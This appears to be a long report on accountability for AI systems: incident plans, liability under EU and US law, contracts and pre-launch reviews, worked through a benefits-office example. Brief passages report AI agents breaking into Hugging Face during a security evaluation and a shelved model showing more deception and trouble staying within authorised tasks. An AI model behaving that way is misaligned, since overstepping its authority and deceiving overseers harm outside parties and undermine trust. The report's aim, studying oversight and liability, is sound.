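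A separate incident plan covers a wider range of safety problems. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff assess how serious the incident is and notify the relevant teams, which contain it and look for the cause. The framework commits OpenAI to meeting legal deadlines for reporting incidents but gives no deadlines for the internal steps. It lists posts that may propose changes to the framework, including the head of preparedness and the general counsel, but no post that can order a model's withdrawal, so an outsider can't tell from it who would make that decision. The unpublished incident plan may well name one, and the framework refers to another document for details of how the company governs deployment.

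Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead a Responsible AI Council of vice presidents from every part of the business, with quarterly oversight meetings. Leaders in each division put policy changes into practice, and "champions" in the product groups help with daily work. The company has incident playbooks on 13 topics, which staff rehearse. Its security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, of which over 600 became full AI safety or security cases.

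This chain of responsibility is clearer than OpenAI's, but it mostly concerns policy. Microsoft doesn't say who can switch off a particular product, how quickly they must decide, or who answers to anyone the product has harmed. When Microsoft deploys another company's AI application, its rules require the team to document an incident plan and to coordinate with the developer "where feasible". A smaller buyer with less influence over its supplier should find out before launch how feasible such coordination is.

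UK financial regulation goes further in tying duties to individuals. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, regulators must approve people before they take the most senior posts. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

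Using a supplier doesn't remove that duty. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly managed its outsourcing for a 2018 IT migration. After the migration, many customers couldn't use their accounts.

The fine came five years after the failure, which shows the limits of the regime. The prospect of a penalty gives managers a strong reason to ask questions before launch, but it doesn't put anyone on call. It can also be unclear who is responsible for an AI system, since a lending model could fall under technology, risk or lending. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial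 system, have suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. A firm needs both, because an accountable executive can make sure that enough people are checking decisions but is unlikely to notice one customer's wrongly blocked payment.

### One wrongful suspension, from complaint to correction

On a Monday, the benefits system flags the claimant whose sister lent her €400. Nobody opens the flag, and her payment stops at five o'clock. The letter arrives on Thursday, and she phones at ten that morning. The office has set a time limit for each step that follows.

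| Time limit | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| During the call | Adler, on the phone line | Records her explanation, asks whether she can pay for rent and food, and alerts Novak and Keller |
| Thursday, noon | Novak | Finds that the system counted a loan as income, and searches for other claims with the same error |
| Thursday, 1 pm | Moreau | Switches off flags based on transfers between private individuals, and puts pending ones on hold |
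| Thursday, 4 pm | Keller | Restores her payment, and those of 11 others whom Novak has found, while checks continue |
| Friday, 4 pm | A caseworker from another team | Checks the evidence of the loan, corrects her record and confirms that the money has arrived |
| Five working days after the call | Brandt | Gets a correction from the vendor and tests it on the 12 files and a set of correct flags |
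| Ten working days after the call | Keller | Writes to all 12 people, explains the error and repays costs such as late-rent fees |

These limits are invented, but they are based on the harm that delay would cause. Moreau has to decide well before five o'clock, when the next payments stop. Keller restores the money before the checks are complete because the claimant may have rent to pay. If one of the 12 turns out not to be entitled to the payment, the office has lost a small sum, which it may be able to recover. When someone misses a limit, the software alerts their deputy, and an hour later it alerts Moreau.

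Only one of the 12 people complained. The other 11 get their money back because Novak's job is to look for the cause, and Novak has the time and access to do so.

Moreau reviews Brandt's test results and then decides when to switch the flags back on. If the vendor needs more than five days, those flags stay off and caseworkers decide which of these claims to check.

The office also has to record why nobody opened the flag on Monday. The five caseworkers had time to check only 50 of that day's 200 flags, so the record should give the workload as the cause rather than blame the caseworker whose list the flag was on. It should go to Moreau, who can reduce the workload.

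## Who is liable when the system causes harm?

The benefits office's chart makes Keller responsible for restoring a payment, but legislation, court decisions and contracts determine who is liable. Being liable means that a person or organisation can be legally required to compensate the claimant or face another penalty. Assigning a task to somebody doesn't change an outsider's rights, so even if the chart makes the vendor responsible for every error, the claimant can still pursue a claim against the office that stopped her money.

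The chart can become evidence, though, because a court deciding whether the office took reasonable care might ask who was supposed to check each flag and how long they had. A chart showing that five caseworkers had 200 flags a day and three minutes for each would help the claimant more than the office.

### How the law divides responsibility

One error can fall under several laws, and they don't all make the same party pay. The details vary by country, but the usual pattern is as follows.

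| Legal basis | Who is usually liable | What the injured person must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Whoever broke a promise to that person | The promise, the breach and the loss |
| Negligence | A careless developer or deployer | Carelessness that caused the harm |
| Product liability | The developer, as manufacturer | A defect that caused certain kinds of harm, but not carelessness |
| Discrimination law | The employer, lender or other decision maker, and possibly its supplier | Unlawful unequal treatment or effects |
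| AI Act | Developer and deployer, each for its own duties | Nothing, because regulators enforce the Act and it creates no right to compensation |

Employers are generally liable for their staff's careless mistakes at work, so an employee who uses the system rarely has to pay damages. Criminal law can be harsher on individuals. After the Uber crash, prosecutors charged the backup driver but not the company.

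A claimant who only wants her payment back may not need any of these laws, since an appeal under benefits law should restore it. Liability matters more for harm that an appeal can't repair, such as an eviction.

### When a buyer takes on the developer's duties

A deployer can become a provider, the AI Act's term for a developer, without writing any code. The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways this can happen with a high-risk system. The benefits system is probably high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions by public authorities to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits.

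A deployer can become a provider by putting its own name or trademark on the system. If a city's communications team renames the tool "CityCheck", the city could become its provider, though in this case a contract can allocate the duties differently. A deployer can also become a provider by substantially modifying the system, which roughly means making a change that the developer's assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Retraining the system on housing records might count. A deployer also becomes a provider if it gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, for example by having a general-purpose chatbot decide who keeps their benefits.

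The original company then stops being the provider of that system, and the deployer takes over duties such as technical documentation and the formal assessment of whether the system complies. Since July 2026, Article 25 has specified the help that the original company must give, including technical documents, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

The company owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An office that ignored such a restriction would have to meet a developer's duties without having the developer's documents. Before launch, a reviewer should therefore ask whether anyone plans to rename, retrain or repurpose the system, and check whether the vendor permits those uses.

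### Monitoring and reporting serious incidents

A deployer that doesn't modify the system still has duties. Article 26(5) requires it to monitor the system according to the instructions (European Commission, *Article 26*). If it has reason to think that even correct use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the developer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. The benefits office can't do this on time if nobody there has the power to halt the system.

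Stricter rules apply to a "serious incident", in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Unlawfully flagging people because of their nationality could qualify, but one wrongly stopped payment might not.

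The deployer must immediately tell the developer about a serious incident, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the deadlines for the developer's own report, which is due as soon as the developer establishes that the system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have done so. The limit is normally 15 days after the developer learns of the incident, but 10 days if someone has died and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The developer can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

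According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours for the deployer. If the developer doesn't answer within 24 hours, its reporting duties pass to the deployer. If a vendor's support line closes on Friday evening, the city could therefore have to file the report and start the investigation itself.

After reporting the problem, the developer must investigate and correct it. But it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. In the benefits office, this could conflict with Brandt's five-day limit for obtaining a correction. Moreau can switch off the faulty flags at once, and Brandt should save a copy of the faulty version and its logs before the vendor changes anything.

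These duties follow the AI Act's postponed timetable. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, confirms this for incident reporting, but the *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives the original date. The difference may matter little in practice, because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify them don't yet apply.

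### Software as a product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies much sooner, from 9 December 2026. It imposes strict liability, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The text published by the Council of the European Union treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer.

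Suppose a hospital's software recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, and a tired nurse gives it to a patient. The patient can claim compensation from the developer if the software was defective, meaning it lacked the safety the public may expect or the law requires. The nurse's mistake doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient, because the directive doesn't allow reductions for what a third party did or failed to do. Warnings in the manual don't make a defective product safe either. The directive also requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable behaviour, including lapses of concentration. A developer that relies on a person to catch its system's errors therefore keeps much of the legal risk when that person misses one.

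The patient still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, which is difficult when the evidence is on the developer's servers. Once the patient has presented enough to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

The court must presume that the product was defective if any of three conditions holds:

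- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The patient doesn't have to explain how the AI works to establish this difficulty. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

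Records from a pre-deployment review could be used as evidence. Some companies may therefore keep fewer records, but a developer without test results would have little to rebut a presumption against it. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software or updates under their control.

The directive has a large gap for systems like the one in the benefits office. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't trigger liability on their own. The claimant whose payment stopped could use the directive only if she also suffered one of the harms it covers.

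The directive also applies mainly to manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so a deployer that merely uses a product is not liable under it. But a deployer that substantially modifies a product and puts it into service counts as a manufacturer. A deployer that retrains a system could therefore take on a developer's duties under the AI Act and a manufacturer's liability under the directive.

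### How far have member states got?

Member states must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had draft legislation, seven had taken initial steps and five had made no known public progress. Of the twelve, Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were the furthest along, so more countries have probably finished since.

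In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely directly on the directive against a private company. Courts there must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

The new directive applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, according to an official correction reported by Reed Smith. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* summary gives the date as "after 9 December 2026", which would exclude the 9th. The copy of the law published by Lexaris confirms that earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. Two hospitals could therefore use versions of the same software under different liability rules if one version went on sale in November 2026 and a substantially modified one in January 2027.

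A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people bring claims that depend on proving fault, including claims against deployers. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. People who lose money or suffer discrimination because of an AI system still have to rely on other laws, most of them national.

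### Can a company blame the AI?

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The reply linked to a page that contradicted it, stating that the airline did not give refunds for travel that had already happened. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, but Air Canada refused the application.

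In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to know that one part was more reliable than another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

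The ruling held the airline liable even though the correct answer was one click away. It doesn't bind other courts, but a company that puts a chatbot on its website should still expect them to treat the chatbot's answers as its own.

California has ruled out a similar defence by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. For example, if an agent deletes a customer's files, the company can argue that the customer ordered the deletion, but not that the agent acted autonomously.

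### Workday and the liability of suppliers

*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a US federal court in California, could show how far a supplier is liable for decisions its customers make. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, says that employers using Workday's recruitment software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He sued Workday instead of the employers. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main claims continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated screening and rejecting applicants to its software.

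In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age discrimination claim. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that she also found it "odd" for a California-based company to argue that the state's civil rights laws didn't apply.

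More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse wider class actions, which it says could cover millions of applicants. Workday says it is only a software vendor, that each employer chooses and configures the features, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026).

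Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most applicants for most jobs get one of those outcomes. To tell whether the features made a difference, someone would need to compare rejection rates for similar applicants, and the data Workday has handed over doesn't include their ages.

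The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone or whether Workday is liable. Even if Workday loses, its customers could be liable for their own hiring decisions, so employers can't rely on the case to pass the risk to their supplier.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times report *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). The case is still open, and if AB 316 applies to the state's claims, OpenAI can't defend itself by saying that the agents acted on their own, but it can dispute that the attack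 was foreseeable.

The alleged harm happened during testing, to a company that was not using the system. Product liability law fits this case poorly because the EU directive covers only products that have been put on the market or into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate over who should be responsible for harm at this stage. For an organisation that tests agents, a review before launch may therefore come too late to prevent the first lawsuit.

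### Does strict liability make systems safer?

European politicians are still arguing about who should be liable when AI causes harm. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports on a European Parliament debate in October 2026 in which Socialists and Greens called for a new AI liability act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. She wants the new act to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act doesn't compensate people who have already been harmed, so it can't replace liability rules for them.

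The economic case for strict liability is that companies take more care when they pay for all the harm their products cause. Under negligence rules, a developer that meets the expected standard of care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has little reason to look for precautions that a court wouldn't think of, or to ask whether it should sell the product at all. The developer also usually knows far more about the product's faults than the injured person does.

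One argument against strict liability for developers is that they pay for the harm but collect only part of the benefit. Suppose a diagnostic system prevents 100 deaths a year and causes five. Five families could sue the developer, but the 100 people who survived pay it nothing extra. If the developer withdraws the system, more people die and nobody sues over their deaths. Strict liability for developers can also give deployers less reason to pay for careful oversight.

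Research on medical devices gives some support to both sides. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) that US laws limiting healthcare providers' liability, mostly for negligence, were followed by less patenting of medical devices, perhaps because doctors had less reason to want safer ones. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), they studied a surge in lawsuits against companies that supplied plastics for implants. Suppliers withdrew from that market, and patenting of implants fell sharply. Neither study concerns AI, and patents measure invention, not injuries. But a company that supplies a general-purpose model could similarly forbid medical uses instead of accepting the risk.

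The EU directive lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. As a compromise, member states may remove this defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it while Germany keeps it for most products, so researchers may eventually be able to compare the results.

Strict liability for developers seems most useful when the developer controls the risk. In the benefits office, much of the harm occurs because flags take effect even if no caseworker has opened them, and caseworkers can check only a quarter of them. If the vendor paid for all of that harm, the office would have less reason to change the rule or hire more caseworkers.

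### What a contract can and can't shift

A contract between two organisations can decide which of them bears a cost, but it can't take rights away from a claimant who never signed it. Under the directive, no contract can limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. The office can pay the vendor to help with monitoring, but the office still has the legal duty to monitor.

An *indemnity* is a promise to cover the other party's losses from certain claims. A vendor's indemnity might cover copyright claims but not wrongful suspensions, or it might lapse if the office changes a setting. The indemnity is worth little if the vendor goes bankrupt. The reviewer should also check whether the contract requires the office to pay for claims against the vendor.

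A *liability cap* limits what one party can recover from the other. Suppose a fault wrongly stops payments to 340 people, and late fees and extra work cost the office €250 a person, or €85,000 in total. This excludes the missed payments, which the office owed anyway. If the vendor's liability is capped at its annual fee of €50,000, the office must pay the other €35,000, even if the fault was entirely the vendor's.

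Contracts matter most for financial losses, which the directive doesn't cover. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses from an AI agent. A business that buys an agent should find out before launch whether its contract leaves it to bear such losses too.

*Audit rights* let the office or an independent expert test the system and inspect the records behind the vendor's claims. They should cover testing after launch, when the office has real errors to investigate. *Notice of model changes* gives the office time to repeat its tests before an update. The contract should also let the office stay on the old version for a while if the new one fails. If the vendor depends on another company's model, it can't reliably promise 30 days' notice when that company gives it five. Article 25(4) requires the developer of a high-risk system and such suppliers to agree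 in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs to comply.

*Access to logs* can decide a case. Under Article 26(6), deployers of high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was liable. The right to sue normally ends ten years after the product went on the market. An office that deletes everything after six months may be unable to show what happened. It should keep important records for longer where data protection law allows, and have the vendor preserve the relevant logs as soon as a serious complaint arrives.

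### The documents to see before launch

A reviewer who isn't a lawyer can still notice that a document is missing or contradicts how the office plans to work. These are the documents to ask for when reviewing the benefits system.

| Document | What to check |
|---|---|
| Signed contract, with all attachments | Indemnities in both directions, the cap, audit rights, notice of changes and access to logs |
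| Statement of who is provider and who is deployer | Whether the office plans any renaming, retraining or new use that would change this |
| Instructions and list of known failures | Whether the planned use, staffing and workload match them |
| Summary of the vendor's agreement with its model supplier | Whether the vendor can keep its promises on notice and technical help |
| Incident plan | Who reports to whom within 24 hours, including at weekends |
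| Sample log for one test claim | The system's version, the flag, what the caseworker saw and did, and when |
| Insurance policies of the office and the vendor | Exclusions for AI, and whether the limits would cover hundreds of claims |
| Record of the review | Test results, unresolved objections and the name of whoever approved the launch |

The office's lawyer should read the contract with the people who will run the system. They may know that nobody answers the vendor's weekend phone line, and the lawyer can warn them if changing a setting would cancel the indemnity. If the vendor won't provide a document, the office can make that document a condition of launch while it can still choose not to buy the system.

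## What do existing reviews ask, and do they change what is launched?

Many companies and governments review AI systems before launch. Their questions cover users, oversight and responsibility, but the reviews differ in who checks the answers and what happens when an answer is inadequate.

### What the question sets ask

Some reviews apply only to the riskiest systems. Microsoft requires a Sensitive Uses review when foreseeable use or misuse of a product could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. In the US government, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules in its 2025 memo M-25-21 for "high-impact" AI, which covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a compulsory questionnaire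 for federal departments that automate administrative decisions. The answers place a system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter safeguards. The EU AI Act's fundamental-rights assessment (Article 27) will apply to public bodies and some companies, such as lenders, that deploy high-risk systems.

The US defense toolkit from Tradewind AI comes closest to asking whether users understand a system. It asks what training ensures that they know the system's limitations, its errors and how to report them, then tells project teams to "Evaluate whether the training was successful". Teams have to define success themselves, so one could test every user while another just counts attendance. OMB requires periodic training and assessment on the particular system so that operators can interpret its output and act on it.

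OMB requires oversight arrangements "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, when practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. Article 27 requires deployers to describe their oversight measures. Canada's questionnaire asks whether people can override the system and whether the department logs the overrides. Canada also requires a person to make the final decision at the two highest impact levels. That rule would help the benefits office more than any question about overrides, because a flag that nobody had opened could no longer stop a payment.

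On responsibility, OMB requires a signature from the person who accepts the risk. Deployers covered by Article 27 must explain what they will do if harm occurs, including how they will handle complaints. Canada asks who is accountable for the system. A name or signature identifies someone to question later, but it doesn't show that this person can halt the system outside working hours.

The general frameworks leave more to the organisation. The NIST framework groups the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and includes a decision on whether to deploy the system. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to have a process for assessing the impact of their AI systems.

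The benefits office could answer most of these questions truthfully and still launch a harmful system. It may have trained its caseworkers, given them a cancel button, named an owner and set up an appeals process. Unless someone asks what happens to a flag that nobody opens, the office might never mention that 150 of the 200 daily flags take effect without anyone reading them.

### Who checks the answers?

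| Review | Who answers | Who checks | Can a bad answer block the launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review | The team building or deploying the product | Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI | Yes for restricted uses; sensitive uses may need more safeguards |
| US rules for high-impact AI | The agency | A colleague who did not help develop the system | Yes, unless the agency waives the rule or an exemption applies |
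| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | The department | Expert peer reviewers, above the lowest impact level | Not by itself, but the two highest levels need senior approval |
| US defense toolkit | The project team | The deployment questions name nobody | The deployment questions contain no such rule |
| AI Act, Article 27 | The deployer | A regulator receives the results | Not by itself, because the regulator does not have to approve them |
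| NIST framework | The organisation | Whoever the organisation chooses | Only under the organisation's own rules |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation | An outside auditor, if it seeks certification | A failed audit can cost it the certificate, not the launch |
| OpenAI's framework for severe risks | OpenAI's staff | An internal advisory group, sometimes with outside experts | Yes, if OpenAI judges the remaining risk too high |

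On paper, the US rules are among the strictest. An agency must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum practices. If it can't access a vendor's code or model, it must still test the system another way, such as by sending it test cases and observing the outputs.

The independent reviewer has only an advisory role, identifying gaps in the impact assessment. The reviewer's objections must go to the person who will sign for the risk, but that person can still accept it.

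### How Microsoft and OpenAI reach a decision

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft handled more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases, almost a quarter of all the cases it has handled since 2019. It also carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products or features, about ten every working day.

At that volume, the company has to decide quickly which products need a close look. Employees answer a few factual questions, and an automated process sends them to the relevant requirements. This can work well for routine products, but a team that misjudges how people will use its product could end up with requirements that are too light. Microsoft has added quality controls to reduce this risk. Its totals show how much reviewing it does, but it gives no count of refused launches alongside them.

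OpenAI has a clearer stopping rule for severe risks. Before deployment, its staff test models for abilities that could contribute to harm such as cyberattacks, biological attacks or loss of human control. The results help them place each model in one of three tiers for each kind of risk. In cybersecurity, for example, a second-tier model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a third-tier model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

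The tests are only proxies. Some can help rule out that a model has reached a higher tier but can't establish that it has, so OpenAI also considers evidence such as experts' attempts to misuse the model. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

OpenAI then judges the risk that remains after safeguards. If that risk is too high, the company does not deploy the model unless further safeguards reduce it to an acceptable level. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI documents why, drawing on advice from its internal Safety Advisory Group and, where available and appropriate, outside experts. The document must include foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold.

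Any organisation could usefully copy that last requirement. The benefits office might write that its approval applies only while it has five trained caseworkers, the number of flags stays within a set limit and the model version is unchanged, so that anyone could see when the approval had stopped applying.

The decision still rests on what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment", and the company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how OpenAI has since added safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. The company also now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

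A favourable decision on severe risks is little evidence that a model is safe to use in an ordinary workplace. For example, a model could be useless to an attacker and still write a summary that leads a caseworker to stop the wrong payment.

### Launches that reviews have stopped or changed

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Safety chief Saachi Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as intended (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

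This is strong evidence that a review can stop a launch, because OpenAI had to give up a planned release. But it is a single case, and outsiders can't compare it with any poor results that OpenAI decided to accept.

Reviews more often change a product than stop it. When Microsoft tested its image generator MAI-Image-1, the team found that the model could add children to a picture when the user had not explicitly asked for them, for example when the prompt was "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the safety filter more sensitive before release, accepting that it would also block some harmless images. This account is more informative than a count of completed reviews because it shows what was tested, what the team found and what changed.

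US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply OMB's minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the standards. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or returned them to pre-deployment, and filled in the compliance fields for the 90 that remained in use.

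The deadline therefore seems to have had some effect. It is hard to tell how much, because an agency might have retired an unused tool anyway, and moving a tool back a stage also exempts it from the requirements. To show that a review made the difference, an agency would need to publish the problem the review found and the change the agency made.

### How a system can get around a review

The simplest way to avoid strict requirements is to classify a system as lower risk. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records management system. These may have been reasonable corrections, since an office assistant isn't necessarily a principal basis for decisions about people's rights. But a reviewer should ask why whenever a system's classification changes shortly before a deadline.

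Agencies can also argue for a lower classification by pointing to a human reviewer. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) argues that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) avoids the high-risk label this way, and that its reasoning is fallacious. OMB's memo gives this objection some support, because a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. An agency could still reply that the person's judgement, not the AI's output, is the principal basis for the decision, but it would need evidence for this.

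OMB also lets an agency waive a requirement if its chief AI officer finds in writing that meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary. FedScoop found few waivers in use. One let the Department of Energy skip the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though the department had not classified the tool as high-impact.

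DHS has since given its chief AI officer broader discretion. Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, reports that the officer can waive any requirement in the department's new directive, even for prohibited uses, and that experts are alarmed. Some power to make exceptions is sensible, because a rule written for one situation can cause harm in another. But if one official can waive every requirement, the safeguards depend on that official's judgement.

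Finally, an agency can miss the deadline. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security (DHS) had not posted updated inventories of their AI uses or answered FedScoop's questions. DHS had limited operations during a partial government shutdown. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) still judged, in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, that DHS and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had failed to meet even minimal transparency standards.

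### Are these reviews just box-ticking?

Critics of checklists argue that people learn to give acceptable answers without changing what they do. Research on surgery suggests that this can happen, but also that checklists can save lives. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) studied eight hospitals that introduced a checklist for surgical teams, and found that deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) found a much smaller fall in deaths at 101 hospitals, from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been due to chance.

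Both studies compared patients before and after hospitals introduced the checklist, so other improvements could have affected the results. Ontario's hospitals also started with a lower death rate, which left less room for improvement. Still, the different results are a reason not to assume that a checklist that worked in one set of hospitals will work everywhere.

AI checklists have much less evidence behind them. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes one for Britain's National Health Service, based largely on problems that staff met when they introduced a system for detecting bone fractures. Drawing on such problems is a good way to find practical questions. Staff then tried the checklist on other projects, but the developers did not count these trials as independent validation, and the trials can't show whether the checklist prevents harm.

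Even when a system has formal approval, there may be little evidence of how it affects people. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials and publications on every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had links to registered prospective trials, and only three had studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. A hospital therefore can't treat clearance as proof that its own patients will benefit, although not every device needs a study of deaths, since some only improve an image or save time. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, also warns buyers that market authorisation isn't enough evidence that a system is safe or fits the local workflow.

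Supporters of written reviews reply that the answers create evidence others can use later. Without the federal inventories, for example, outsiders would have had only the agencies' assurances. A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but the agency's inventory listed the independent review as incomplete and the monitoring plans as unfinished. The State Department's inventory gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

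This works only if the record is complete enough. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) advises agencies that are unsure whether to include a use to include it, unless it falls under a listed exclusion. Agencies must also report a retired use in one more inventory before removing it. Anyone who wants to know which systems an agency dropped therefore has to compare the inventories before the entry disappears.

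The wording of the questions matters too. "Have staff received training?" invites a yes, while a request for a test result requires somebody to have run the test. The benefits office could rewrite its questions like this:

| Easy to tick | Harder to answer without evidence |
|---|---|
| Do caseworkers understand the system? | How many of the five knew what happens to an unopened flag, and when did you test them? |
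| Can a person override the system? | How many of the 60 planted errors did caseworkers cancel, and how many correct flags? |
| Is there a stop procedure? | In the last drill, how many test payments stopped after the order to halt? |
| Is someone responsible? | Who can halt the system tonight, and who covers for that person? |
| Can claimants appeal? | How long did the test claimant wait for the missing money? |

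People can fake these answers too, but a false number is easier to disprove than a vague assurance. The reviewer can ask for the test files or repeat part of the drill.

### Did none of 12 clinical studies describe oversight after launch?

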